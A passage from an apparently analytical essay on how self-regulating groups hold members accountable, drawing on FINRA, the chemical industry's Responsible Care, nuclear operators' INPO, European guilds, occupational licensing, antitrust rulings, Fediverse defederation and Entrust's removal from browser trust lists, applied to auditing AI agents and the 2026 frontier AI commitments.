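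This weakens the case for relying on verified operators alone. Preventing identity resets makes a bad record permanent, but the record deters nobody if enough clients ignore it. AI purchasing agents may check records more diligently than people do, since checking takes them almost no effort, and operators with bad records would then find it harder to survive on clients who don't check. A group could also refuse to admit anyone whom another group had expelled, but that might make it easy for established groups to blacklist a competitor.

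Firms also punished women more harshly than men. In *When Harry Fired Sally* (2022), the same three economists found that women were 20 percent more likely than men to lose their jobs after misconduct and 30 percent less likely to find new ones, although the women's misconduct was less costly on average. The gap disappeared in firms with as many women as men in management. Members who judge one another may go easier on people like themselves, so an association dominated by large operators might go easier on large operators.

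FINRA has sometimes failed to use its power over whole firms. It gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", which can also oblige them to set money aside for future claims. Fortune (2026) reports that FINRA gave no firm the label in the first year, although a consultancy that advises securities lawyers had found at least 13 that seemed to deserve it. The consultancy used public information on complaints, regulatory cases and ties to expelled brokers, so FINRA almost certainly had the evidence too. Confidential records might have led FINRA to judge some of these firms differently, but that seems unlikely to explain all 13 cases.

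### A chemical industry code without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The leak damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry, and in the late 1980s the main American trade association made a code called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members promised to reduce pollution, prevent accidents and consult the people living near their plants. They reported on their own progress, with no outside checks.

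Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used government data on toxic releases from more than 3,000 American factories between 1987 and 1996, giving more weight to more dangerous chemicals. They estimated each factory's expected releases based on its size and industry, and counted it as relatively clean if it released less than that. They then compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

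Dirtier companies were more likely to join Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code of conduct. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. The industry association that ran the program had not expelled any company for breaking the code. A company could therefore use the Responsible Care name to reassure the public without spending much on cleaner production, and the worst polluters had the most to gain from doing so.

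King and Lenox couldn't assign companies to the programme at random, so something else about the members may explain part of the difference. In a later study, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this and also found that members' plants polluted more than comparable plants.

But the same two economists found in another study that year, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, that Responsible Care had reduced accidents by about two thirds. Both results can be true. An explosion makes the news and can bring new laws for the whole industry, while a little extra pollution goes unnoticed and is hard to trace to any one company. Companies may also save money by preventing accidents in their own plants. If this explanation is right, a weak group may still prevent failures that would embarrass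 all its members, but neglect those that harm only clients or neighbours.

An association might or might not punish careless auditing, because a missed fault that lets someone steal $50 million would attract much attention, but most missed faults never do any visible harm. An association without inspections might take great care over well-known clients and very little over the payments company.

### Why nuclear operators inspect one another

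In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open. A valve had stuck open in much the same way eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators recovered in time, but nobody had passed a clear warning to the operators in Pennsylvania. Before the end of 1979, the nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share such lessons and inspect every plant.

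The political scientist Joseph Rees studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the companies' belief that another meltdown might turn the public and the government against every reactor in the country, including the best-run ones. Since 1975, federal law has also required every reactor owner to contribute if an accident at any one plant costs more than that plant's own insurance covers.

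INPO's inspection teams include staff from other companies' plants, who know what shortcuts to look for. A team spends about two weeks at a plant, watches people work, and gives the plant a rating. INPO keeps the ratings from the public but shares them with the companies' chief executives. The executives meet every year and learn in front of one another whose plants are doing badly. The companies' mutual insurer also uses the ratings to set premiums.

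This pressure didn't always work by itself. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the owner's board of directors, blaming senior management, and the company's two top executives soon left. INPO could usually persuade companies to change without mentioning the commission, which Rees calls a gorilla in the closet, but the companies knew it could intervene.

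Safety improved greatly in the years after Three Mile Island. It's hard to say how much of this was due to INPO, because the commission tightened its own rules at the same time. Both also missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant, which they had inspected for years. In March 2002, workers there found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin lining.

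Most of the nuclear companies were also regional monopolies, so they lost no customers by helping one another, an advantage auditors would lack. The federal commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended that oil companies create a similar institute, but warned that they compete with one another and guard their technology more closely than nuclear companies do. Rival auditors would have reason to exaggerate one another's mistakes, or to agree to overlook them. INPO's secrecy probably makes plant staff more candid, but the same secrecy would be a problem for auditing, because clients need to know which auditors are good.

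### What makes a group act against its own members?

These organisations differ mainly in how much each member suffers from another's failure and in who looks for trouble.

| | Damage to other members from one failure | Who looks for misconduct | Can it exclude a member? | Public authority behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State bars | Tiny | Mostly clients who complain | Yes, through the courts | State supreme court |
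| FINRA | Small | Inspectors and clients | Yes | SEC |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Large only after a disaster | The members themselves | Yes, but it never did | None for the code |
| INPO | Possibly ruinous | Inspectors and staff from other plants | Works mainly by peer and insurance pressure | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |

The power to expel members seems to matter less than one might expect. The chemical association had that power and never used it, while INPO got results by other means. A group needs a penalty that its members fear, a reason to impose it, and a way to know when to do so. It has a reason when one member's misconduct harms the others, and it can learn of misconduct through inspections.

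Inspections can also help when one member's misconduct does only a little damage to the others. If the group has paid an inspector, no member has to decide whether watching a colleague is worth the trouble. But the group as a whole must still stand to lose enough from misconduct to keep paying inspectors and act on what they find, and a public regulator can help most with this.

Suppose that expelling a careless auditor would cost the association 30 in lost dues. If it dismisses the complaint instead, there is a one-in-four chance that clients find out and take away business worth 60. The expected loss is only 15, so the association protects its member. Now suppose that a regulator reviews one in five dismissed complaints and fines the association 100 for each one it should have upheld. This raises the expected loss by 20 to 35, so expelling the auditor becomes cheaper. The regulator can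 do this without inspecting any auditors itself, because it only has to make protecting a cheat more expensive than punishing one, as Florence did in its dealings with Pisa.

The SEC has this kind of role in finance. It approves FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its decisions and can penalise FINRA itself. Appeals are especially important because most brokerages can't practically do business without belonging to FINRA (Cato Institute, 2026), so an unfair expulsion could destroy a firm. The institute also describes how the SEC has gradually taken more control over FINRA's rules and decisions. Effective supervision may require this, but at some point it becomes reasonable to ask why the regulator shouldn't do the whole job.

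The usual argument for self-regulation is that the industry knows more and can act faster. *Governing AI Without Agencies* gives another reason to think that AI self-regulation will remain attractive in the United States. Congress moves slowly, and recent Supreme Court rulings have made it harder for federal agencies to interpret and enforce the law. But the same weakness would make it harder for an agency to supervise a self-regulatory organisation. The unused "restricted" label and the Axiom Ince case show that even established supervisors can't ensure that a regulator acts in time.

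### The 2026 agreement among AI developers

AI developers are now having this argument about themselves. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) says he proposed a federally supervised self-regulatory organisation in April and that Google adopted a similar structure in its own plan in June. The White House chose something much looser. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

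Major AI developers promised to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give their oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking other systems. They also agreed to outside audits and reviews by an independent committee of each company's board. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

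In December the companies set deadlines, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December, each is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they aim to have held the first board reviews. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

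Critics doubt that the agreement is enough. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that it needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can decide how much oversight to accept. Six days before the signing, Steele (2026) argued more generally in a Roosevelt Institute essay, *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace ...*, that the history of finance shows self-regulatory organisations could be only one part of AI regulation. He also warned against rules that would entrench a few large companies.

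Supporters reply that voluntary promises are better than nothing while Congress can't agree on a law. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the agreement a start, and Trump argued that the models are too complex for outsiders to inspect easily. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) considers the agreement a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions unanswered.

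So far, the critics have the stronger argument. The agreement looks a lot like Responsible Care in its early years, which was also a code without penalties, adopted after an alarming incident. It has two advantages over that code. Only six companies are involved, so each has more to lose from another's disaster, and outside auditors will review what they do. But each company will hire its own auditor, and none has agreed to any consequences if the auditor finds a problem.

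Even if the companies keep every promise, the agreement won't help the payments company choose an auditor. It covers the firms that develop the most advanced models, but not the agents that other people build with those models or the operators who run those agents. A dishonest operator could use a model from any of the six companies without having promised anything.

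## What do entry rules protect, and whom do they shut out?

An association of auditors can protect clients from dishonest auditors only if it can refuse to admit them or expel them. Without that power, anyone could use the association's name, and clients would learn nothing from an auditor's membership. But members can also use that power to keep out good auditors who would charge less.

### Expulsion only hurts if membership pays

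In a simplified market, only members of the association may sell audits, and each auditor does one audit per period at a cost of 20. The price of an audit is 60 minus the number of auditors, so each auditor the association keeps out raises the price by 1. A member can gain 95 by cheating once, but the association then expels it for good. The discount factor is 0.95, as in the earlier examples.

| Members | Price of an audit | Profit per member each period | Cost of expulsion to a member |
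|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 35 | 25 | 5 | 95 |
| 20 | 40 | 20 | 380 |

With 40 members, an auditor only breaks even, so it loses nothing by being expelled and it cheats. With 35, it would lose as much from expulsion as it would gain by cheating. Clients pay 5 more for each audit but get honest work, which may be a good bargain.

The members have no reason to stop there, though, because their combined profit rises from 175 a period with 35 members to 400 with 20. Clients lose about 412 a period from that change. The members gain 225 of it, and nobody gets the rest. The fifteen excluded auditors may be just as honest as the twenty who remain.

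Both associations can truthfully say that good earnings keep their members honest. A client can't tell which one is overcharging without knowing how much an auditor could gain by cheating, and auditors know this far better than clients do.

Clients are safer if outsiders may sell audits too. Clients will then pay extra for a member only if they think its work is worth the difference, so the association can't raise members' prices just by admitting fewer people. In most European towns before the nineteenth century, outsiders had no right to compete with guild members.

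### Seventeen thousand observations of guilds

Craft guilds were associations of masters, who owned workshops and employed other people. Historians used to argue about guilds from a few well-documented cases, but the economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie points out that almost any theory fits at least one guild. For her book *The European Guilds* (2019), she collected 17,384 observations from 1,032 sources, covering 23 societies and more than eight centuries. Some record what a guild did, such as inspecting cloth, and others are figures, such as the share of new masters who were masters' sons. The sample isn't random, because records survive for only a minority of guilds, but it is much harder to dismiss than a handful of examples.

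Anyone who wanted to practise a guild's trade had to join, and the entry fee averaged more than a year's income, according to Ogilvie's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guilds*. But in sixteenth-century Paris the grocers charged a journeyman, a trained worker without his own shop, about nine years' wages, as she reports in *The Economics of Guilds* (2014).

Many people couldn't join a guild at any price. Almost all guilds excluded women and Jews. Some Spanish guilds rejected boys whose skin was darker than quince jam, and some German ones required proof that all eight of an applicant's great-grandparents were born legitimate. A master's widow could usually keep his workshop going, but often only if she stayed unmarried or paid extra.

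Ogilvie argues that the guilds did more than follow the customs of their time. Prejudice was common outside the guilds too, but masters often wanted to employ women and Jews, and customers wanted to buy from them, so the guilds needed rules and penalties to prevent this. In 1669 a town court fined the weaver Hannss Schrotter a maidservant's yearly wage for letting a female servant weave.

Guild entry depended less on skill than one might expect. Fewer than a tenth of the master ribbon-makers in Rouen got in by serving an apprenticeship. More than half were masters' sons who hadn't served one, and a third had bought a special privilege.

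Guild inspectors checked each piece of work, and nobody could legally sell work that failed. This kept cheap goods from people who wanted them. In 1661, for example, a German guild refused to put its seal on Jacob Zeyher's cloth, which it called terrible and very cheap, even though Zeyher said his customers in Offenburg liked it that way.

Yet the guilds usually punished their own members' bad work too mildly to prevent it. One inspector said in 1660 that the sealing of cloth was done very badly, and that anyone who mentioned it "incurs great enmity". Wholesale merchants inspected goods themselves before buying.

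Guilds could shut people out because rulers helped them. Courts closed illegal workshops and sometimes fined their customers. In return, guilds gave rulers money, loans, political support and help with collecting taxes. From 1598 to 1760, one German weavers' guild spent the equivalent of 115 days of a master's earnings a year on lobbying and disputes with outsiders. In a guild of fifty masters, that would have been just over two days' earnings each, a small price for keeping competitors out. Customers lost more in total, but each lost too little to make fighting the guild worthwhile.

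A marketplace for AI agents could play the ruler's part by allowing only one association to sell audits and taking a share of the higher fees.

In a few places the barriers to entry fell suddenly, which gives some idea of how many people they had kept out. Some Dutch towns forced their guilds to lower them in the 1750s, and many poorer people, especially women, entered the trades. When France abolished its guilds in 1791, tens of thousands of men and women applied to do work that guilds had controlled. Other things were changing too, most obviously in revolutionary France, but people wouldn't have rushed into these trades if they had already been free to enter them.

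### What guilds may have done well

S. R. Epstein made the best-known case for the guilds. He thought they had on balance been good for Europe's economies, according to *S. R. Epstein (1960–2007) and the Guilds*. In *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe* (1998), he argued that they arose to teach skills a worker could use anywhere. A master has little reason to teach such skills if his apprentice can leave once the apprentice becomes useful, and a guild could make the bargain safer for both. Epstein also argued that travelling workers spread new techniques from town to town, and that guilds rewarded inventors with a temporary monopoly.

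Ogilvie accepts that some guilds trained people well and that guild masters invented some new techniques. But the same crafts often flourished without guilds in England and the Low Countries, where masters and apprentices made private contracts. In Italy, 60 percent of guilds had no training requirements. Between a third and a half of guild apprentices dropped out, though some may have left because they had learned enough. A guild's monopoly was permanent and protected every master, including those who invented nothing, so it rewarded inventors much less precisely than a patent does.

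Ogilvie has the stronger case on training. Epstein's argument wouldn't help an association of AI agents much anyway, because an operator can copy a skilled agent in minutes and doesn't need to keep an apprentice for seven years.

The argument about quality is more relevant. A buyer far from the workshop can't judge the maker, but may know which guild's goods have lasted. Ogilvie names Gary Richardson among the scholars who think guilds solved this problem. In *Guilds, laws, and markets for manufactured merchandise in late-medieval England* (2004), he examined the town charters, guild charters, statutes and court rulings that were supposed to have given English guilds their monopolies. He concluded that they granted no monopoly in the modern sense. If he is right, some guilds had to win customers by making good products. Ogilvie replies that guilds often enforced privileges that no law had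 given them, but England was also one of the places where guilds grew weakest.

By the late seventeenth century, London's merchants could largely ignore the guilds. In a sample of 850 merchants, only 38 percent had joined one. A member of any London guild could practise any trade, so no guild controlled its own trade. The clockmakers' and spectacle-makers' companies had stopped regulating who could enter, and newcomers from neighbouring trades helped make England's precision instruments the most advanced in Europe. Amsterdam's craft guilds charged low fees and sometimes admitted women and Jews.

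England, Holland and Flanders had the weakest guilds and the fastest growth in Europe, while Germany, Spain and Sweden had strong guilds and stagnated. Ogilvie warns that wars, taxes and landlords also held back the stagnant countries. She thinks weak guilds did less harm than strong ones but were hardly ever useful.

Her evidence for that last point comes largely from goods such as cloth, which an experienced merchant could inspect before he paid, so he had little need of a guild's seal. The payments company can't inspect an audit in the same way. An association that kept nobody out of the market might therefore be worth more to the company than a weak guild was to a cloth merchant.

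### What licences do to wages, jobs and prices

About one in five employed American adults holds a licence that the government requires for certain jobs. States often disagree about which jobs need one. For example, Texas licenses opticians but Louisiana doesn't, and Minnesota licenses dental assistants but Wisconsin doesn't. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) uses these differences to estimate the effects of licensing. It compares each occupation in each state with the same occupation in other states and with other occupations in the same state. This works only if, for example, opticians in Texas aren't unusual for some reason other than licensing.

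Kleiner and Soltas found that licensing an occupation raised wages by 15 percent and hours per worker by 3 percent, but reduced the number of people working in it by 29 percent. The higher wages made up for only about 60 percent of what workers lost by spending time on required training. They reason that if a licence had made an occupation more attractive overall, more people would have entered it.

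They similarly judge the effect on customers by how much customers spent. If customers had valued the extra training more than it cost them, they would have spent more on the occupation's services, but the figures for wages, hours and employment together imply that they spent about 16 percent less. Customers thought the work was better, which made up for about 80 percent of the rise in price. Overall, licensing reduced the value that workers and customers got from the occupation by about 12 percent, and workers bore 70 percent of the loss.

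These figures come from occupations that only some states license. Every state licenses doctors and lawyers, so researchers can't compare states that license them with states that don't. Kleiner and Soltas found that customers gained more from licensing in occupations that more states license. If the pattern continues, licensing makes people better off in the occupations that every state licenses. This is an extrapolation, but it makes sense that governments would agree most about licensing work in which mistakes are serious and hard for customers to see. Auditing software that holds other people's money is probably closer to medicine in this respect than to fitting glasses.

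### Do customers want a licence or a good review?

*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (2020), by Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, uses data on more than a million requests from a website where Americans hire people for home repairs. Professionals could upload a licence, and the site showed a badge once it had checked the document, typically six days later. The length of the delay was more or less random, so the researchers could compare how often customers hired the same person just before and just after the badge appeared.

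The licence badge made no measurable difference to a professional's chance of being hired, which jumped as soon as their first review appeared. In a separate survey of people who had recently paid for home improvements, fewer than 1 percent named a licence among the top three reasons for their choice. The final version of the study, by Farronato and colleagues (2024), adds some evidence that customers treat reviews and licences as substitutes.

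Customers might ignore licences because they assume everyone has one, so the researchers also checked whether stricter rules led to better work. On their scale, Rhode Island's rules for plumbers are one step stricter than average. A plumber there needs five years of experience, has to pass two exams and pays $737. Massachusetts's rules for painting contractors, who only have to pay $250, are one step more lenient than average.

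Each step towards stricter rules reduced the number of quotes a customer received by 2.2 percent and raised the final price by 3.2 percent. For jobs likely to cost more than $1,000, each step raised the price by about 21 percent, although that estimate is less certain. Customers were no more likely to give a five-star rating or use the site again under stricter rules.

This is good evidence against strict licences for work that customers can judge, but much weaker evidence about security audits. Farronato and colleagues acknowledge that a customer may not learn until much later that a roofer ignored basic safety, and that their data could miss rare but very costly mistakes. A client who rates an auditor on the day the report arrives knows even less about the quality of the work than the roofer's customer does. Reviews of home repairs also come from people who hired someone, while most of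 the reviewers in the ERC-8004 agent registries that Xiong and colleagues examined may have been fake.

### Two lawsuits over what a profession may control

In 1971 a couple buying a house in Fairfax County, Virginia, needed a lawyer to check that the seller owned it. The first lawyer they asked wanted 1 percent of the property's value, the minimum fee on a list published by the county bar association. They wrote to 36 others, and none of the 19 who replied would charge less.

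The county association was voluntary and couldn't punish anyone for ignoring the list. But every lawyer had to belong to the Virginia State Bar, which had said that a lawyer who habitually charged less than the list could be presumed guilty of misconduct. The State Bar had never disciplined anyone for this, but the threat was enough to make lawyers follow the list.

In *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), the US Supreme Court ruled that a county bar association's minimum fees were price fixing. The association argued that law was a learned profession, not commerce, but the Court found no such exception in antitrust law. The Court also rejected the State Bar's defense that it was a state agency, because the state had never required it to set minimum fees. The justices considered the fees especially harmful because clients needed the service and only lawyers could legally provide it. They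 left states free to license professions, and said that a purely advisory list of fees would raise a different question.

Forty years later the Court heard a case about North Carolina's dental board, which had tried to keep outsiders from working at all. Practising dentists, elected by other dentists, held six of the board's eight seats. In about 2003, people who weren't dentists began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about danger to customers.

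North Carolina's dental board sent at least 47 letters ordering teeth whiteners to stop, often warning that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime. It also encouraged shopping malls to evict them. State law didn't say that whitening teeth counted as dentistry, but the whiteners stopped working in the state anyway.

The board claimed that antitrust law didn't apply to it because it was part of the state government. The Court disagreed, by six votes to three, in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015). When competitors in a market control the board that regulates it, the state must actively supervise the board, and having an unused power to intervene isn't enough. The supervisor can't be a competitor in that market. It must review what the board decided as well as how it decided, and be able to change or cancel the decision.

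A private association of auditors would have even less claim to this protection, unless a state adopted its rules as public policy and supervised them. In the United States, it would therefore take a serious legal risk by publishing minimum prices or threatening outsiders. The rulings do less to prevent an entrance exam that is simply too hard, because the association could say that it wanted to protect clients, and that might be hard to disprove in court. The Court's conditions for supervising a public board would therefore make good rules for a private association. Someone who doesn't sell audits should be able to review a rejected agent's work and overturn the decision.

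### Licences for AI agents

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, suggest that markets may need something like occupational licences for agents, because general-purpose agents behave unpredictably and ordinary contracts can't fully control them. Agents might need special training before they could work in law, finance or critical infrastructure. Some might be limited to approved platforms where others could monitor them. Hadfield and Koh leave open whether governments or private bodies should issue the licences, and how the rules should change as agents improve.

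They don't work out who would fail to get a licence. Small operators would probably suffer most, because a large operator could license one agent and spread the cost over a thousand copies of it. Human licensing doesn't work this way, since a large hospital and a small clinic both need a licensed doctor for every doctor's job. Suppose a test costs $20,000 and an operator changes its agent's underlying model often enough to need four tests a year. An operator selling 40,000 audits a year would pay $2 per audit, and one selling 200 would pay $400.

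Agents built on open-weight models, which anyone can download and change, might also be left out. A licensing body that approved models would struggle with them, because every operator could have a different version and the original developer couldn't vouch for any of them. The body might find it easier to approve only models that stay on a developer's own servers. That would exclude operators who use open models to save money or because their clients don't want to send secret code to another company.

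It would be fairer to test the finished agent, whatever model it uses, and hold its operator responsible. An operator could still swap in a worse model after the test. But an operator using a closed model could cheat in a similar way by changing the agent's instructions or tools, so the association would need surprise checks in both cases.

An association that demanded a long record would shut out newcomers. Hadfield and Koh mention research suggesting that long records can lead clients to concentrate on a few agents with good histories and neglect others that may be just as good. They also ask whether an agent that broke a contract, perhaps by accident, should stay on a blacklist forever. Erasing old records would help newcomers and agents that had made honest mistakes, but also cheats. The association could judge skill by an agent's last few hundred jobs and keep a permanent record only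 of proven fraud.

Guilds demanded proof of ancestry partly to keep people out. Even a reasonable identity check could exclude some people unintentionally, such as honest developers who lack papers or live in a country whose documents the association can't verify.

### Tests, deposits and probation

Existing members are less likely to set an absurd test if they have to pass it too. New licensing laws often exempt people already in the occupation. Kleiner and Soltas note that this puts the cost on later entrants, which would explain why existing practitioners often support licensing. An association of auditors could regularly give applicants and members the same code with known faults and hide their names from the examiners. It would admit any applicant who did at least as well as the weakest quarter of members. If members made the test harder, some of them would fail it too.

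A deposit could replace most of the high price that makes expulsion a deterrent. In the example at the start of this section, a member who would forfeit a deposit of 95 has no reason to cheat, even if it earns no special profit. If the association pays interest, so that tying up the money costs an operator only 1 percent a period, the price could fall to about 21 and the market would have room for 39 auditors. The deposit would still exclude operators without 95 to spare. But members would get their money back when they left, and the existing members would gain nothing by asking for a larger deposit than they needed. By contrast, guild masters could profit from high entry fees, which also gave them a reason to admit untrained people who could pay.

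Probation would let operators who can't afford the full deposit start with small jobs, which need only a small deposit, while other members checked more of their work. Friedman and Resnick found that newcomers have to accept some disadvantage at first wherever people can change their names. Probation could last years for a human apprentice, but an agent could do 200 small audits in a few days. The association should say in advance how many jobs are enough, or members could keep a competitor on probation forever. Probation is better at revealing poor skill than bad intentions, since a patient thief can behave well until the jobs become valuable. The size of the jobs should therefore grow no faster than the deposit.

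### Several groups in place of one

If there were several associations, an operator rejected by one could apply to another. Competition would also make it harder for any of them to raise prices by staying small. In the example, suppose each association chooses its size to maximize its members' combined profit, taking the size of the others as given. One association would admit 20 auditors, and the price would be 40. With two, there would be about 27 auditors in total and a price of about 33. With seven, there would be five auditors in each and a price of 25, just high enough to deter cheating if members left no deposit. With eight or more, membership would be worth too little, and auditors would cheat again.

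No real market has such a convenient number, but both extremes are dangerous. A single association can exploit clients. If there are very many, expulsion from one means little, and an operator may look for whichever asks the fewest questions. American financial advisers who lost their jobs over misconduct often found new ones at firms more tolerant of it.

An association that pays for its members' bad audits has a reason not to be more lenient than the others. Clients could help by comparing how often each association's audits fail, if all associations published their results in the same form. The associations could also share the evidence behind an expulsion but let each decide whether to admit the expelled operator, so that none could blacklist a competitor everywhere. Founders of a new association should have to put up enough money to cover a serious failure, which would make it expensive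 to set up a sham one.

Guild history gives some support to this idea. In England and the Low Countries, towns competed and limited each other's ability to get special privileges from the government, which Ogilvie considers one reason that guilds weakened there. In Florence and Lyons, a single guild might include several occupations, whose quarrels hindered harmful agreements. An association that included both companies that buy audits and operators that sell them might also struggle to agree on high prices.

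### Leaving the door open to non-members

Voluntary certification would protect clients from high prices even if there were only one association. Any operator could sell audits, but only members could use the association's name. If an unaffiliated auditor charges 20 and a client thinks hiring a member instead would save it 8 in expected losses, the member can't charge that client more than 28. A client with a small program and little to lose could hire the cheaper auditor, as Jacob Zeyher's customers bought his cheap cloth. The association could also publish a score for each auditor, rather than only a pass or fail, so that clients could choose between levels of quality.

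This works less well when someone other than the client bears the loss. If the payments company buys a cheap audit and thieves empty the accounts, its customers may lose their savings despite having no say in the choice. Kleiner and Soltas leave such harm out of their calculations, but they mention danger to passers-by as a possible reason to license construction workers. For software that holds the public's money, a government could reasonably require a certified auditor. It should then accept certificates from any association that meets its standards, and from operators who pass the same tests without joining one.

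A voluntary certificate can also become compulsory in practice without any law. The home-repair customers ignored the licence badge, but an AI purchasing agent could check for membership every time, and thousands of companies might leave the same "members only" filter on because it was the default. An operator outside the association would then have no buyers for its audits, even though it could legally sell them. A marketplace could reduce this risk by keeping the filter off by default and listing non-members alongside members, with their prices and test scores.

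## Has group accountability worked among strangers on the internet?

Guilds and professions mostly dealt with people who couldn't easily change their names. On the internet, anyone can open an account, put up a website or rent a mail server in minutes. People who run social networks, browsers and mail systems often can't do much about one stranger, so they act against the organisation behind the stranger. Their experience is probably the closest we have so far to a trial of accountable groups in an open population.

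### Cutting off a whole server

The Fediverse is a social network of thousands of independent servers, most of them running Mastodon or compatible software. Each server has its own administrator and rules, but its users can follow and reply to people on other servers. An account's name includes its home server, much as an email address does, so anyone can see where a user belongs.

Only the administrator of a user's home server can warn the user or remove their posts. If a user of one server harasses people on another, the second server's administrator can put up with the harassment, ask the first server's administrator to step in, or block the first server completely, which is known as defederation. Defederation stops all messages between the two servers, including those from users who did nothing wrong. On Mastodon, it also deletes the follows between their users.

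Colglazier, TeBlunthuis and Shaw (2024), in *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity*, studied what users did after such blocks. They collected about 104 million public posts and checked daily which servers had announced new blocks. They then selected active users who had replied to someone on the other side before the block, 258 on blocked servers and 150 on the servers that blocked them.

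Administrators don't block servers at random, so comparing users' posting before and after a block could mislead. The researchers therefore matched each user with a similar one who hadn't gone through a block, based on how much they posted, how often they replied to people on other servers and how large their home servers were. If posting fell more among the blocked users than among their matches, the block probably explains the difference.

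| | Median change in posts, from the 13 weeks before a block to the 13 weeks after |
|---|---|
| Users on blocked servers | −135.5 (−21.9%) |
| Similar users | −18 (−9.5%) |
| Users on blocking servers | −54.5 (−10.7%) |
| Similar users | −53.5 (−11.1%) |

In the main statistical model, a typical user on a blocked server went from 24.9 posts a week just before the block to 19.6 just after it, while a similar user elsewhere posted 22.8. Users on the blocking servers posted no less than the similar users they were matched with. A Fediverse administrator loses almost nothing by blocking another server, whereas Florence lost trade whenever it shut out the merchants of Pisa. This makes the threat of a block credible, but it also makes it easy for administrators to block servers for poor reasons.

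The blocked users didn't become more polite. The researchers scored posts with Perspective, a program that estimates how likely people are to find a comment rude or disrespectful, and found no measurable change on either side. This isn't surprising, since a blocked server's users usually aren't told about the block or who caused it. Anyone who wants to harass people can also start on a tolerant server or move to one later.

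The study found no evidence that a single block makes a group reform its members, but it doesn't rule out every benefit. It didn't track what the administrators of blocked servers did, and if they expelled the offenders, those users would mainly have shown up in the data as people who stopped posting. It also left out users who went through blocks on more than one day, so it doesn't show what happens to a server that most of the network blocks. A block does protect the blocking server's users, who no longer hear from the people who were bothering them.

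The harm falls on many users who had probably done nothing wrong. Colglazier and colleagues selected the 258 users only for having replied to somebody on the server that later cut them off, not for bad behaviour.

### How browser makers expelled Entrust

A browser that connects to a bank's website needs to know that the site really belongs to the bank. A certificate authority checks who controls the site and signs a digital certificate to vouch for it, and the browser accepts certificates only from authorities on a list. Almost any authority on the list can vouch for almost any website, so a single dishonest or hacked authority could help criminals impersonate nearly any site (Ma, Austgen and colleagues, 2021, *Tracing Your Roots*). In 2011 attackers broke into an authority called DigiNotar and forged certificates for well-known sites. Microsoft, Mozilla and Apple all removed it from their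 lists within about two weeks.

In these cases, the authority itself has usually done wrong by checking something badly, and the websites it vouches for are its customers. The browser makers' experience is therefore better evidence about how to deal with an association that doesn't do its job than about whether members will watch one another.

Authorities have to follow detailed rules to stay on the list. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires full outside audits at least once a year, with no gaps between the periods they cover, and a public report of every failure, however small. Since June 2026 authorities have also had to enter each certificate in a public log before issuing it. Chrome's trust doesn't automatically transfer to a company that buys an authority, and the authority must normally give 30 days' notice of the sale. A similar rule would make it harder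 for a dishonest operator to buy an established association for its good reputation.

In 2020 Entrust, a long-established certificate authority, issued certificates that broke a technical rule and at first decided not to revoke them. After criticism, it promised Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, that in future it would plan to revoke faulty certificates within the required 24 hours or five days.

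In 2024 Entrust had to revoke 26,668 certificates within five days because they lacked a required piece of information. By 1 May it had revoked only 55 percent of them, according to Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues*. Mozilla considered the original mistakes relatively minor and was more troubled by Entrust's response, which included a deliberate decision to keep issuing faulty certificates.

Revoking a certificate makes work for the website's owner, who is the certificate authority's customer. The people a bad certificate might deceive pay the authority nothing. In an earlier incident, Entrust named eight customers who had resisted immediate revocation, some because they made no system changes at the end of the year.

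In May 2024 Mozilla asked Entrust, a certificate authority, to explain what had gone wrong and how it would fix it. Entrust replied on 7 June. On 27 June Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced that Chrome would stop accepting new Entrust certificates by default, after six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Mozilla made the same decision on 31 July. Wilson (2024) wrote in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS* that Entrust's new commitments weren't meaningfully different from the ones it had broken.

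Both companies gave website owners about four months to find another authority and let existing certificates run until they expired. Mozilla also supported a plan for Entrust to keep vetting customers on behalf of another authority, SSL.com, which would take responsibility for the certificates. But Entrust (2025) announced in January that it had sold its public certificate operation to a competitor, Sectigo, and it completed the handover in September.

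### Did other authorities behave better?

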